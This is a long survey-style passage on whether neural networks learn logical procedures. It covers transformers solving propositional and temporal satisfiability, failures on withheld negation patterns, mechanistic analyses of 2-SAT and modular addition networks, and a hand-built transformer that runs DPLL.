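The test is easier than it looks because many of the possible outputs are correct. Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, examined the propositional data that Hahn and colleagues used, in which each formula has at most five variables. Each variable can be true, false or left out, which gives only 242 possible outputs, and on average 29% of them satisfy a given formula. Among outputs that give all five variables a value, the average is 50%, so a model that picked every value at random would be right about half the time.

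The data also contain no unsatisfiable formulas. A model trained on them never has to recognise that a formula has no solution, so even a perfect score would not show that it can decide satisfiability. In a preliminary experiment, Langedijk and colleagues added unsatisfiable formulas, with a special token as the correct output, and saw no significant change in their results.

### One solution to learn from, several that are correct

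Hahn and colleagues generated a million random formulas of up to 35 symbols and trained a transformer on 800,000 of them. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the formulas use equivalence (↔), which is true when both parts have the same value, and exclusive or (xor), which is true when they differ. A SAT solver supplied one solution per formula, reduced to the values needed to make the formula true.

The network was an encoder-decoder transformer with six layers in each half. The encoder processed the whole formula at once, and the decoder then wrote the assignment token by token, drawing on the encoder's output and producing no chain of thought. The close copy that Langedijk and colleagues later trained has about 1.8 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards.

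On new formulas from the same generator, 96.5% of the transformer's outputs were correct, but only 58.1% matched the solver's. For b ∨ ¬(a ∧ d), for instance, the solver made a false and the transformer made d false. Either choice satisfies the formula, but the transformer's answer would have counted as a mistake in training.

Hahn and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the network learned what the formulas mean rather than how to imitate the solver. Their results support this interpretation. The network gave a different solution from the solver's on 41.9% of formulas, and about 92% of those solutions were correct. If it had only been imitating the solver, its failed imitations should have been correct about as often as guesses, somewhere between 29% and 50% of the time.

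Rote memorization is no better an explanation. In the replication by Langedijk and colleagues, the network solved 93.8% of the formulas it had trained on and 94.1% of new ones, and it reproduced the solver's exact solution about equally often on both.

The network also learned some of the solver's tendencies. In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) report that their small transformer matched the solver's solution on 57.9% of the test formulas. They gave the same test to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, with four examples in the prompt and no training on the task. It solved 99.7% of the formulas but matched the solver's solution on only 25.6%. This suggests roughly how often a capable model without that training matches the solver by coincidence, but GPT-5.2 has tendencies of its own, such as how many variables it usually mentions.

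The argument is also weaker for harder formulas. Hahn and colleagues trained another network on satisfiable sets of clauses with up to 15 variables, made with the generator of Selsam and colleagues. Of this network's solutions, 65.1% were correct and 56.6% matched the solver's. When its solution differed from the solver's, it was correct about one time in five. That is far below 92%, though probably still much better than guessing, because nearly unsatisfiable formulas have few solutions.

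### Sequences of states

Linear temporal logic, which engineers use to specify how hardware and software should behave, adds time to propositional logic. Its formulas describe an endless sequence of states. "Always a" requires a to be true in every state. "b until a" requires a to become true at some point and b to be true in every state before that. Satisfiability is still decidable, but it is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, and it contains NP. A solution is a list of states followed by a block that repeats forever.

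For the formula "*b* until *a*, and *a* until not-*a*", the solver made *a* false and *b* true in the first state and *a* true in the second. The transformer made *a* true in the first state and false in the second. Both sequences satisfy the formula, whatever happens after the second state.

Hahn and colleagues trained one set of networks on random temporal formulas and another on formulas that use "and" to join patterns from a set of 55 common in practical specifications. The best networks had eight layers. The table gives their results in percent, along with those for propositional logic.

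| Training data | Test data | Same as solver's solution | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random propositional, up to 35 symbols | Same kind | 58.1 | 96.5 |
| Random propositional, up to 35 symbols | 35 to 50 symbols | 35.8 | 86.1 |
| Random temporal, up to 35 symbols | Same kind | 83.8 | 98.5 |
| Random temporal, up to 35 symbols | Up to 50 symbols | 67.6 | 92.2 |
| Practical patterns, up to 126 symbols | Same kind | 69.1 | 96.8 |
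| Random temporal, up to 126 symbols | Practical patterns | 1.0 | 24.7 |
| Practical patterns, up to 126 symbols | Random temporal | 0.5 | 38.5 |

The result for short random formulas is reliable. In *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol (2024) trained the same kind of network from scratch and got 98.2%.

The results on longer formulas depend on how the network represents position. Transformers usually encode a token's position in the string. Hahn and colleagues instead encoded its position in the formula's tree, as the path of left and right turns from the main connective. Accuracy on the longer propositional formulas was 86.1% with tree positions and 75.7% with ordinary ones.

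They also collected 5,704 combinations of practical patterns, up to twice as long as any in training, that the solver had failed to solve within a minute. The transformer solved 83% of them, taking about 15 seconds each on a single processor. It can't have copied the solver's answers, since the solver had found none for these formulas. But a formula that is slow for this solver isn't necessarily hard to satisfy, because the solver first builds an automaton that represents every solution, while the transformer needs to find only one.

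The last two rows of the table are harder to reconcile with an understanding of the logic, because the networks failed on most of the formulas, much as BERT did when Zhang and colleagues changed the generator. The network trained on random formulas solved 81.8% of the 55 practical patterns individually, but only 24.7% of the formulas that combined them. Hahn and colleagues nevertheless see further support for their view in the fact that almost none of the correct answers in these rows matched the solver's.

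A small handwritten formula shows a similar weakness. It has four conditions, each requiring a to stay true until a different combination of truth values for b and c occurs. A solution keeps a true while b and c go through all four combinations, one per state. All of Hahn and colleagues' models failed on it. One made b and c both true, then both false, then both true again, and never reached the other two combinations. Most could solve a version with two such conditions.

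### Mirror images

Langedijk and colleagues found a statistical pattern in the propositional data that is unrelated to logic. When a connective joined two parts, the right part was usually longer, averaging 5.5 symbols against 2.7 for the left. They swapped the two parts throughout each test formula, changing "A and B" to "B and A", for example. This left the solutions unchanged because every two-part connective in the data is symmetric. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 56.6%, and from 93.7% to 68.5% for a network with tree positions.

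They fixed this by swapping the parts at random in half the cases and retraining. The new network scored about 94.5% on both the original formulas and their mirror images. They kept the old solutions as training answers, although the solver would have given a different one for about half of the rearranged formulas. The network learned just as well from solutions the solver would not have chosen, which is further evidence against copying.

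Işık and Li instead renamed the variables in the training data so that they always first appeared in the solution in the same order. The renaming doesn't change the logic, but a standard transformer trained on these data scored 41.6% on ordinary formulas, down from 95.6%. Renaming the variables at random during training brought the score back to 93.9%. In both experiments, the network treated formulas alike only where the training data had varied enough to force it to.

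### Withholding one combination at a time

New random formulas contain the same small combinations of connectives as the training data, so a network could score well on them without being able to combine the connectives freely. Langedijk and colleagues therefore made seven training sets, each lacking one combination, and tested each network on the combination left out of its training set.

| Withheld combination | Share of formulas | How they removed it | Transformer's accuracy on it |
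|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" applied to "and" | 41% | ¬(A ∧ B) became ¬A ∨ ¬B | Large drop |
| "Not" applied to "or" | 41% | ¬(A ∨ B) became ¬A ∧ ¬B | Large drop |
| "Not" applied to xor | 25% | ¬(A xor B) became A ↔ B | Large drop |
| "Not" applied to the variable b | 47% | Deleted the formulas | Little or no drop |
| "And" with a negated left part | 52% | Swapped the parts, or merged two negations into ¬(A ∨ B) | Little or no drop |
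| "And" with xor as one of its parts | 26% | Deleted the formulas | Little or no drop |
| Equivalence with a negated part | 49% | Deleted the formulas | Little or no drop |

Rewriting a formula leaves its solutions unchanged, so the network still trains on the same answers. The remaining combinations can also express everything that the withheld one could, so in principle the network loses nothing it would need.

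Random formulas test this poorly because, if the main connective is "or", the network can satisfy one part and ignore the other, which may contain the withheld combination. Langedijk and colleagues added 8,301 short formulas built from templates, many of which can't be solved without handling the combination. A random guess succeeds on 26% of them, and networks trained on the full data scored at least 97.5%.

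They compared four encoders, each with the same kind of decoder. When trained on the full data, a transformer with ordinary positions scored 94.1% on new formulas, and one with tree positions scored 91.0%. An LSTM, which processes the symbols one after another, scored 89.7%. A graph network, in which each symbol exchanges information directly with the symbols above and below it in the formula's tree, scored 87.0%.

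The networks handled the missing combination in most cases. A transformer trained without "not b" could still use it, presumably because its training data included "not" in front of the other four variables. Only the graph network had trouble with formulas with xor inside "and", scoring 76%.

With negated connectives, however, some transformers gave answers that would be right if the "not" were missing. One trained without "not" in front of xor answered ¬(a xor b) by making a true and b false, and one with ordinary positions, trained without "not and", answered ¬(e ∧ b) by making both variables true. Langedijk and colleagues checked this more widely by deleting the "not" and comparing the outputs. The transformer with ordinary positions was the most likely to answer as if the "not" were missing, and the graph network and the LSTM were the least likely.

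Unfamiliar strings of symbols can't be the whole explanation. Withholding "and" with a negated left part also removes a pair of neighbouring symbols from the training data, since "&" is then never followed by "!", yet the transformer handled that pair well at test time. The networks also had not become worse at the connectives. Their accuracy on formulas without the withheld combination did not change, and their answers on those formulas differed from the original network's about as much as the answers of two copies trained from different random starting points.

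Part of the difficulty in finding solutions may come from "not". A network can satisfy "A and B" by satisfying each part, which it has already learned to do. To satisfy "not (A or B)", it has to make an "or" false, which is a different skill from making one true. Training on the other combinations gives it some practice, for instance when an "or" is part of an equivalence, but it can often avoid making the "or" false by choosing a different value elsewhere.

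### What built-in structure repaired

Tree positions helped with "not and" and "not xor". A transformer with them solved ¬(e ∧ b) but still got ¬(a xor b) wrong. The graph network and the LSTM solved both formulas. The LSTM was the best of the four on xor and also solved ¬((a xor b) xor e), which the graph network got wrong. The LSTM has no access to the formula's tree, so processing symbols in sequence must help in some other way. None of these networks did as well on negated connectives as on the other withheld combinations.

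All four encoders failed on "not or" when it was left out of training, even in formulas as short as ¬(a ∨ b), which is true only when both variables are false. For ¬(e ∨ c), the LSTM made e false and left c unassigned. That would have been a correct solution to ¬(e ∧ c), and "not and" was in its training data.

Some of the difference between the connectives may be due to chance. Of the four ways to assign two variables, three satisfy "not (a and b)", two satisfy "not (a xor b)" and only one satisfies "not (a or b)". A network that detects the "not" but only guesses at an assignment will therefore score best on "and" and worst on "or". This makes the improvement on "and" weaker evidence that the handling of negation was fixed than the LSTM's success with nested xor is.

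### From single variables to whole formulas

An earlier study of the same task may help explain why "not b" might be easier than "not (a or b)". In *DecoderLens*, Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) passed the output of an earlier layer of a trained network's six-layer encoder directly to the decoder. The decoder then produced an assignment from that output.

After one or two layers, the answers were no better than chance. After the third, they were usually right for simple conjunctions such as a ∧ ¬b ∧ c ∧ ¬d, where each variable's value can be read off separately. The third layer handled xor formulas in much the same way, making negated variables false and the others true. For ¬d xor ¬a, it made both a and d false, which is wrong because ¬d and ¬a then have the same value. The fourth layer corrected this by making d true.

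The fourth layer often failed on formulas whose parts depend on one another, especially those with one xor or equivalence inside another. The last two layers solved many of these. For b xor (b ∧ a), the fourth layer wrongly made both variables true, and the fifth corrected this by making a false. The last two layers also shortened answers that were already right. About a fifth of their outputs were the previous layer's answer with some variables removed. For ¬b ∧ (c ∨ a), the fourth layer gave values to all three variables, and the fifth dropped c, which was not needed.

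On this evidence, the network handles a "not" in front of a variable early and locally, and works out how variables constrain one another only later. A negated connective belongs to the later stage, since its "not" doesn't apply to a single variable. This is consistent with the failures on withheld combinations, although the 2023 network had trained on all of them. The decoder learned to use only the final layer's output, so a wrong answer from an early layer doesn't prove that the information is missing. The layer may hold it in a form that the decoder can't use. The method also doesn't show how a layer reaches its result. Finding that out requires reverse-engineering the network's circuits.

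### Knowing a connective without being able to combine it

Hahn and colleagues and Langedijk and colleagues reach different conclusions about nearly the same network, but their findings are compatible. The network can find solutions that differ from those of the solver that generated its training data, so it has learned something about which assignments make a formula true. It can also use "or" correctly and apply "not" correctly to variables and other connectives, but not to "or". In logic, negation is a single operation that reverses the truth value of whatever it applies to. The transformer seems to have learned a separate rule for each connective that it saw negated. When the training data include every combination, these separate rules score about as well as a real understanding of negation would, so Hahn and colleagues' main test could not have distinguished the two.

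A transformer can avoid the problem if its design forces it to evaluate the innermost parts of an expression first. Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, built one with 280 learnable parameters that applies the same layer repeatedly. A position code counts brackets to find the most deeply nested parts, and each pass replaces those parts with their values. By the time the model applies "not" to an "or" expression, it has already reduced that expression to a 0 or a 1. After training on expressions with one or two levels of nesting, the model evaluated expressions of any depth without error.

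Less specialised transformers can sometimes handle unseen combinations too. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained a small transformer on chains of two operations on whole numbers, such as a bitwise "and" followed by xor, and withheld one of the 49 possible pairs. The network had to infer the operations from an example and then apply the second to a new number. It solved some of the problems for every withheld pair tested, and did better than methods that only interpolate between training examples. Its accuracy roughly halved when it no longer wrote down the intermediate results.

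Both networks had the advantage of starting from known values, so they could compute the inner part first and use the result in the next operation. Hahn and colleagues' network had to choose values that satisfied the formula, and for ¬(a ∨ b) the right choice depends on the "not" outside the brackets.

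## What algorithm does a trained transformer run inside?

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly inferred a network's method from its right and wrong answers. In mechanistic interpretability, they instead try to work out the method from the network's attention heads and neurons. This takes a lot of manual work, so most complete analyses are of very small networks. For example, Palumbo and colleagues analyzed a two-layer 2-SAT network that got 99.76% of its test formulas right, and found that it runs something close to a truth table.

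### A truth table in 34 neurons

The network's formulas all had ten clauses and at most five variables, and it gives its answer at the colon that ends each one.

The first layer works as a parser. In each clause, the position of the second literal attends mainly to itself and to the literal before it, so its vector represents the whole clause. The order of the two literals has little effect on later computation, which is correct because "p or q" and "q or p" mean the same thing.

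The second layer gathers these clause vectors at the colon and passes the result to a feed-forward network with 512 hidden neurons. Only 34 of those noticeably affect the answer, and all 34 push it towards "satisfiable". If none of them is active, the network answers "unsatisfiable".

Each of the 34 neurons responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. Neuron 185, for example, responds when a formula is true with the first three variables false and the last two true. In the simpler of the two descriptions that Palumbo and colleagues give, 19 neurons respond to a single assignment and the other 15 to two or three. Together, the 34 neurons cover all 32 assignments to five variables. Strong activation in any one of them is enough for the model to answer "satisfiable", so the last step works roughly as an "or".

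A single neuron can check an assignment because a clause fails only when both its literals are false. With five variables, each assignment falsifies ten of the 40 possible clauses, one for each pair of variables. The neuron can start from a positive value and subtract a large amount for each of those ten clauses that appears in the formula. It then stays active only if none of them appears, which means the assignment satisfies the formula. Palumbo and colleagues show that attention followed by one neuron can carry out this computation, though the trained neurons match it only approximately.

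### Enumeration and implication on one formula

The standard fast method for 2-SAT follows chains of implications instead of listing assignments. The table shows how both methods handle the same four clauses. Assignments give the values of p, q and r in that order, with T for true and F for false.

| Clause | Assignments it rules out | Implications it gives |
|---|---|---|
| p or q | FFT, FFF | not-p → q, not-q → p |
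| not-p or q | TFT, TFF | p → q, not-q → not-p |
| not-q or r | TTF, FTF | q → r, not-r → not-q |
| not-q or not-r | TTT, FTT | q → not-r, r → not-q |

A network that enumerates assignments would need eight detectors here, one per assignment. Each clause turns off two of them, and the four clauses together turn off all eight, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Following the implications gives the same answer. q implies r, which implies not-q, and not-q implies p, which implies q. Either value of q therefore leads to a contradiction.

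Without the last clause, the detectors for TTT and FTT stay active and the formula is satisfiable. The chain from q now stops at r and never reaches not-q.

The two methods give the same answer for every formula, but their running times grow at very different rates. The implication method uses two literals per variable and two arrows per clause, and its running time grows in proportion to their number. The running time of enumeration doubles with every added variable. Even if every neuron covered three assignments, twenty variables would take about 350,000 neurons. Longer formulas are also a problem because attention averages over the clauses, so one falsified clause among a hundred changes the result much less than one among ten.

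Apart from scattered errors, the network has learned a bounded procedure. Nothing in its training favoured a method that scales, because every formula had the same number of clauses and at most five variables. The architecture probably also favoured enumeration, because all 32 checks can run in parallel in one layer. Following a chain of implications takes several sequential steps, and this network has only two layers.

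### How well the description fits

To test their description, Palumbo and colleagues wrote it as a program that parses the clauses, works out which neurons are active, and combines the neurons with "or". They also built translations in both directions between the program's values and the network's vectors. A good description should pass four checks, which they call axioms.

- **Prefix equivalence:** run the program from the start up to some step. The result should match the network's state at the corresponding point.
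- **Component equivalence:** give one step of the program the network's own state from just before that step. The result should match the network's next state.
- **Prefix replaceability:** run the program up to some step, translate the result into vectors and let the network finish. The final answer should stay the same.
- **Component replaceability:** replace only one step of the network's computation with the program's version. The final answer should again stay the same.

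They wrote two versions of the second step. In the simple version, a neuron is active if at least one assignment on a short list satisfies the formula. The detailed version uses small decision trees, in which some assignments can also switch a neuron off. For example, neuron 36 is active if TTFFF satisfies the formula and FTFTF does not. The table gives the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the percentage of formulas that fail each check. Where the output column has two numbers, the first is for the simple version.

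| Check | Parsing | Neurons, simple | Neurons, detailed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004 | 30.9 | 18.2 | 0.29 or 1.28 |
| Component equivalence | 0.004 | 30.9 | 18.2 | 0.43 |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.18 | 0.29 | 1.28 | 0.29 or 1.28 |
| Component replaceability | 4.18 | 0.29 | 1.28 | 0.43 |

Both versions are weakest at matching individual neurons. The simple version gets the pattern of active neurons wrong for up to 30.9% of formulas, and the detailed version for up to 18.2%. A formula counts as a failure if even one of the 34 neurons differs, so these figures overstate how often individual neurons are wrong. If the mistakes were independent and evenly spread, each neuron would be wrong about 1% of the time in the simple version and 0.6% in the detailed one.

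The version that more accurately describes the neurons is less accurate at predicting the final answer. One likely reason is that none of its trees makes a neuron respond to TFTFF or TTTFT, so the program fails to recognize a formula as satisfiable if its only solution is one of those two assignments. The simple version covers all 32 assignments and therefore decides every five-variable formula correctly, while the network itself occasionally makes mistakes.

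The low rates in the neuron columns also depend on how Palumbo and colleagues translate the program's result back into vectors. They count a neuron as active when its value exceeds 0.5, but set active neurons to 2 in the translation. Without this boost, the answer changed for about 13.5% of formulas with the simple version and 24.9% with the detailed one. The real network often reaches "satisfiable" by adding up several moderate activations, so its last step is a weighted sum that only behaves like an "or".

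The prefix checks are meant to catch errors that build up from step to step. To show this, Palumbo and colleagues damaged their own program by replacing each parsed clause with a random one 1% of the time. The results of the component checks on the later steps didn't change, but the prefix error for the final answer, using the detailed version, rose from 1.28% to 3.15%.

### From stored answers to trigonometry

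A transformer trained on another small task learned a more efficient method. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. There are only 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them.

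The network first memorized the training pairs, which is easy with so few examples. It soon answered all of them correctly but failed on most other pairs. Its accuracy on new pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%, but only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed generalization is called grokking.

The method that the network ended up with treats numbers as angles. For a frequency k, it represents a number a by the cosine and sine of wa, where w = 2πk/113. It then combines the angles of the two inputs with the standard identities:

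cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Adding 113 to a sum turns the angle by a whole number of full circles, so sums with the same remainder get the same angle. The score for each possible answer c is the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At the correct answer, every cosine equals 1. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly, since some wrong answer always scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. With five frequencies, the cosines add up at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

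Nanda and colleagues tested this by removing frequencies from the network's output. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five key frequencies and improved slightly when they removed all the others.

They then followed the same frequencies through training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training answers without using these frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it used them increasingly to produce its training answers, but its performance on new pairs barely changed. That performance improved only in the last phase, when the network lost its memorized answers. After 9,000 passes, most of the general method was already in place, but test accuracy alone would have suggested that the network had only memorized.

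Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, drove the networks to drop the memorized answers, because the trigonometric method needs smaller parameters than storing thousands of answers. Without weight decay or some similar constraint, the networks never generalized. The delay before generalization disappeared when there was enough training data.

In 2026, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* found the same delay and identities in an image-generating model, so the method isn't unique to transformers. It is still limited to one modulus, because the angles are fixed for that modulus.

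Palumbo and colleagues also applied their four checks to this explanation, and the network and the program matched on every test pair. For the middle step, they counted two internal states as equal if both had the same effect on the final answers. When they instead compared the cosines and sines rounded to one decimal place, every pair failed. The network gets the right answers by a method that closely follows the trigonometric formulas, but its internal numbers don't exactly match those in the formulas.

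### Exact methods that skip the steps

A network that avoids the step-by-step procedure may still compute the correct result. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied this for finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states that process a string one symbol at a time. Unlike the statistical shortcuts in SimpleLogic, a shortcut here is a solution that is exact on every string of a given length but uses far fewer layers than the string has symbols.

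The simplest example is a light switch. Each symbol either flips the switch or leaves it alone, and the task is to tell whether the light is on at the end. An automaton updates its state at every symbol, but a transformer can use attention in a single layer to count all the flips at once and then check whether the count is odd.

A more general method merges neighbouring steps, much as a network can merge if-then rules. Each symbol corresponds to a function from old states to new ones, and two consecutive functions can be combined into one. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can simulate every finite automaton this way, using a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the string's length. Many automata, including the switch, need only a fixed number of layers.

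Shallow solutions are interesting only if they are reasonably narrow, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a wide enough shallow network can always store the answer to every possible string. The 2-SAT network also substitutes width for depth, though to a lesser degree, by using a detector for each assignment instead of a sequence of deductions.

In their experiments, shallow transformers learned shortcuts for many kinds of automata with ordinary training. But these shortcuts did poorly on data from a different distribution, including strings of lengths not seen in training. For the switch, a plausible explanation is that the network learns which counts are odd only for the counts in its training data. Transformers trained to write down intermediate states learned the step-by-step method instead.

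This makes it harder to tell from a drop in accuracy why a network fails on data from another generator. The network may have relied on a loose correlation, as BERT did with the number of rules, or it may have learned a sound method whose parts are accurate only over the range of values in its training data.

### Three methods for one chain of rules

In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) found that small transformers learned three different methods for nearly the same problem. The network gets five implications between letters, such as K→F, C→D, B→C, A→B and D→E, and has to decide whether another implication, such as A→E, follows. There are about 469 billion possible problems.

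In the first experiment, the network learned to write out the chain before its verdict: A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E, yes. Two layers with one attention head each and no feed-forward network, trained on 3,072 examples, were enough. Networks that converged got essentially every new problem right, but only about a fifth of training runs had converged after 250 passes through the data.

The second layer performs most of the computation using induction heads, a common attention pattern that finds an earlier occurrence of a symbol and copies what came after it. After writing A, the network finds the rule that starts with A and copies its conclusion, B. After the comma, it looks for a rule that starts with B. At the end, it checks whether the conclusion it was asked about appears among those it has written. On new problems, more than 99% of the attention in the two look-up steps went to the right place.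 This procedure is forward chaining for rules with one premise, applied one rule at a time.

The parts formed at different times. At one stage of one training run, the network wrote every chain correctly but gave the correct verdict only 54.7% of the time, because the final check had not yet developed.

In the second experiment, the network had to answer in one pass. Even with six layers, eight heads and up to 150,000 examples, it got nearly all its training problems right but did no better than chance on new ones, a rare case of rote memorization. Six layers would in principle have been enough to follow five rules.

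The third method was to count the distinct letters in the problem. A two-layer network trained only on the answers learned to do this on an earlier version of the data, in which every positive example used all five rules and every negative one contained an extra letter to break the chain. Maltoni and Ferrara found no induction heads in the network, and further tests showed that it was counting letters.

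A network can also follow a chain inside a single pass, given enough layers and suitable training. Maltoni and Ferrara repeated an experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues in which a six-layer transformer has to give the path from the root of a tree to one of its leaves. The correct first branch depends on the rest of the path. The network solved 99.9% of the problems by working backwards from the leaf, one level per layer, before it produced any output. When the path was longer than six steps, it traced several pieces in parallel and joined them in the last layers, although nobody has explained exactly how. When Maltoni and Ferrara replaced the full path with a yes-or-no answer and removed a hint from the data, accuracy dropped to between 50% and 60%.

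### The same logic in larger models

Textbook procedures usually start by finding the relevant rule. In *A Implies B* (2024), Hong, Dikkala and colleagues examined whether transformers do the same. A typical problem has two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and facts such as "A is true", "B is false" and "D is true". The model must give the value of C and begin its proof with a relevant fact, here "A is true".

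A three-layer transformer trained only on slightly longer problems of this kind reached 100% accuracy, but it mixed the steps together. Its first two layers picked out facts with a decisive truth value (true for an "or", false for an "and"). The third layer selected one of these facts that belonged to the rule in question. A separate signal from the second layer indicated whether the question was about the two-premise rule or the simple chain.

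Hong and colleagues tested that signal by changing it. When they subtracted it on questions about the simple chain, the network consistently began a correct proof for the other rule. The reverse change redirected the network's attention as expected, but in more than 90% of cases the network did not produce the right first fact for the simple chain. They had therefore found a real control signal, but had not fully explained what the network does with it.

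Google's Gemma-2-9B, a general language model from 2024, had a more orderly circuit on a version of the problem with only "or" rules. Thirteen attention heads formed four groups, which found the relevant rule, passed it on, looked up the facts and chose the answer. When Hong and colleagues ran only these heads on the real question and gave all the others activations from an altered question, the model kept 94% of its usual preference for the right answer. Removing any one group destroyed that preference. But Gemma was the less accurate of the two models, writing a correct proof only about 83% of the time.

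In later work, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and Pan (2026) looked for common patterns of computation in two Qwen3 models on problems that take one or two logical steps. Maltoni and Ferrara caution that studies of pretrained models usually describe broad stages without showing how the network encodes a rule or ties a variable to its value. A sophisticated statistical shortcut could produce the same stages.

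### Predicting failures from the method

A good explanation of a network's algorithm should let us predict its mistakes. In *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (2023), Zhang, Tigges and colleagues trained transformers on input-output examples of recursive functions, which solve a problem by applying themselves to a smaller part of it. For instance, a recursive function that adds one to a binary number changes a final 0 to 1. If the last digit is 1, it changes that digit to 0 and adds one to the rest. The transformers learned shortcuts instead of the recursion. By reconstructing these shortcuts, the researchers correctly predicted 91% of the failures on one function.

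The 2-SAT analysis similarly suggests that the network's method would fail with a sixth variable. Test accuracy on five-variable formulas can't reveal this, since a network that followed implications would score just as well. Inspection can also show whether a network counts letters or follows rules, and whether it has a general method that its memorized answers still hide.

But an explanation of one network may not hold for another. Even on modular addition, changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes.

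The available checks also don't always single out one explanation. Suppose a network uses 1/x at some step where a proposed description uses x. The two carry the same information, so a check that only swaps in values the description treats as equivalent can't distinguish them. Palumbo and colleagues show that their checks can, provided the translation between the description and the network is linear. If the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, it can do part of the computation itself, and a wrong description can pass.

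## Does training on a solver's written steps teach the procedure?

The 2-SAT network did all its reasoning in two layers and checked every assignment in parallel. With a chain of thought, a model can take one step at a time, and an experimenter can show it which steps to take. A solver records what it assumes, deduces and takes back on each problem. The model trains on this record, or trace, by predicting each token from the ones before it. On a new problem, it writes the trace itself before answering.

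Pan and colleagues tested this on 3-SAT in a paper published at ICML 2025. They first built a transformer by hand that follows the DPLL procedure, then trained other transformers on DPLL-style traces to see whether they would learn the procedure.

### Deduction by counting literals

The hand-built network represents each clause as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per literal. With three variables x, y and z, the entries stand for x, y, z, not-x, not-y and not-z, so the clause "not-x or y" becomes 0 1 0 1 0 0. A partial assignment, which gives values to only some of the variables, becomes two lists, one marking the literals that are true and the other marking those that are not false. If x is true and the other variables have no value yet, the first list is 1 0 0 0 0 0 and the second is 1 1 1 0 1 1.

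The dot product of two such lists is the number of places where both have a one. This is enough for the three checks that DPLL needs:

- The formula is satisfied if every clause has at least one true literal.
- There is a conflict if some clause has no literal left that could be true.
- If a clause has exactly one literal left that could be true, that literal must be true.

For the third check, the network adds up the lists of all clauses with exactly one such literal and caps each entry at one. It then erases the entries of variables that already have a value, and the remaining entries are new deductions.

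The table shows four clauses during a search. Each numbered column lists the literals in each clause that could still be true at that step, and its heading lists the literals set to true so far.

| Clause | List | x | x, y | x, y, z | not-x | not-x, z | not-x, z, not-y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not-x or y | 0 1 0 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| not-x or not-y or z | 0 0 1 1 1 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
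| not-y or not-z | 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x or z | 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The search begins by assuming x, which leaves one literal in the first clause. That clause's list is 0 1 0 1 0 0, and erasing the entries for x and not-x leaves 0 1 0 0 0 0, which is y. With x and y both true, the second clause requires z and the third requires not-z. The network writes one token at a time, so suppose it writes z first. Every literal in the third clause is then false, which is a conflict.

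The network backtracks and replaces the assumption x with not-x. The fourth clause then requires z, and the third requires not-y. Every clause now has a true literal, so the formula is satisfiable. The whole trace is "assume x, y, z, backtrack, not-x, z, not-y, satisfiable."

A single attention head can run each check on all the clauses at once. To test for satisfaction, the head scores each clause by the negative of its number of true literals, and scores the first position in the text, which belongs to no clause, −0.5. If some clause has no true literal, its score of 0 is the highest, so the head attends to it and returns 0. If every clause has at least one, they all score −1 or lower, so the head attends to the first position and returns 1. The other two checks work in a similar way. For deduction, the first position scores −1.5, so the head attends to the clauses with exactly one open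 literal whenever there are any, and the feed-forward network turns the average of their lists into the deduced literals.

The network has seven layers. The first four find where each clause and each attempt begins and collect the tokens into lists, and the fifth runs the three checks. The last two layers and the output step then choose the next token by a fixed order of priority. If the formula is satisfied, the network writes "satisfiable". Otherwise, if there is a conflict, it writes "unsatisfiable" when no assumption is left to change and backtracks when one is. After backtracking, it copies the assignments made before the last assumption and then writes that assumption's negation. If none of these cases applies, it writes a deduced literal, or makes a new assumption if there is nothing to deduce.

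### A different network for each size

The theorem of Pan and colleagues guarantees such a network for any limits of p variables and c clauses. The network has 7 layers and 5 attention heads, and its number of parameters grows in proportion to p². It writes at most

p × 2^(p+1)

steps. The number of clauses doesn't appear in this bound because each check covers all of them together.

For 20 variables the bound is about 42 million steps, but deduction prunes most of the search. On the random formulas that Pan and colleagues tried, no trace for p variables was longer than 8p × 2^(0.08p) tokens, or about 485 tokens for 20 variables.

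The network's size depends on the number of variables, p, because its lists have two entries per variable. Doubling the number of variables doubles the length of the lists, and the matrices that turn one list into another get about four times as many entries. Longer text also requires larger parameter values. Attention gives every position some weight, and the small weights on irrelevant tokens add up as the text gets longer, so the network needs sharper attention, and therefore larger parameters, to keep the checks accurate. Pan and colleagues varied the sharpness and found that when it was too low, accuracy fell as the number of variables rose.

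PARAT, a tool written to confirm that the design works, turns a short program into the parameters of a transformer. The resulting network, built for up to 20 variables and 88 clauses, gave the right answer on every formula in 51 test sets of 2,000 formulas each.

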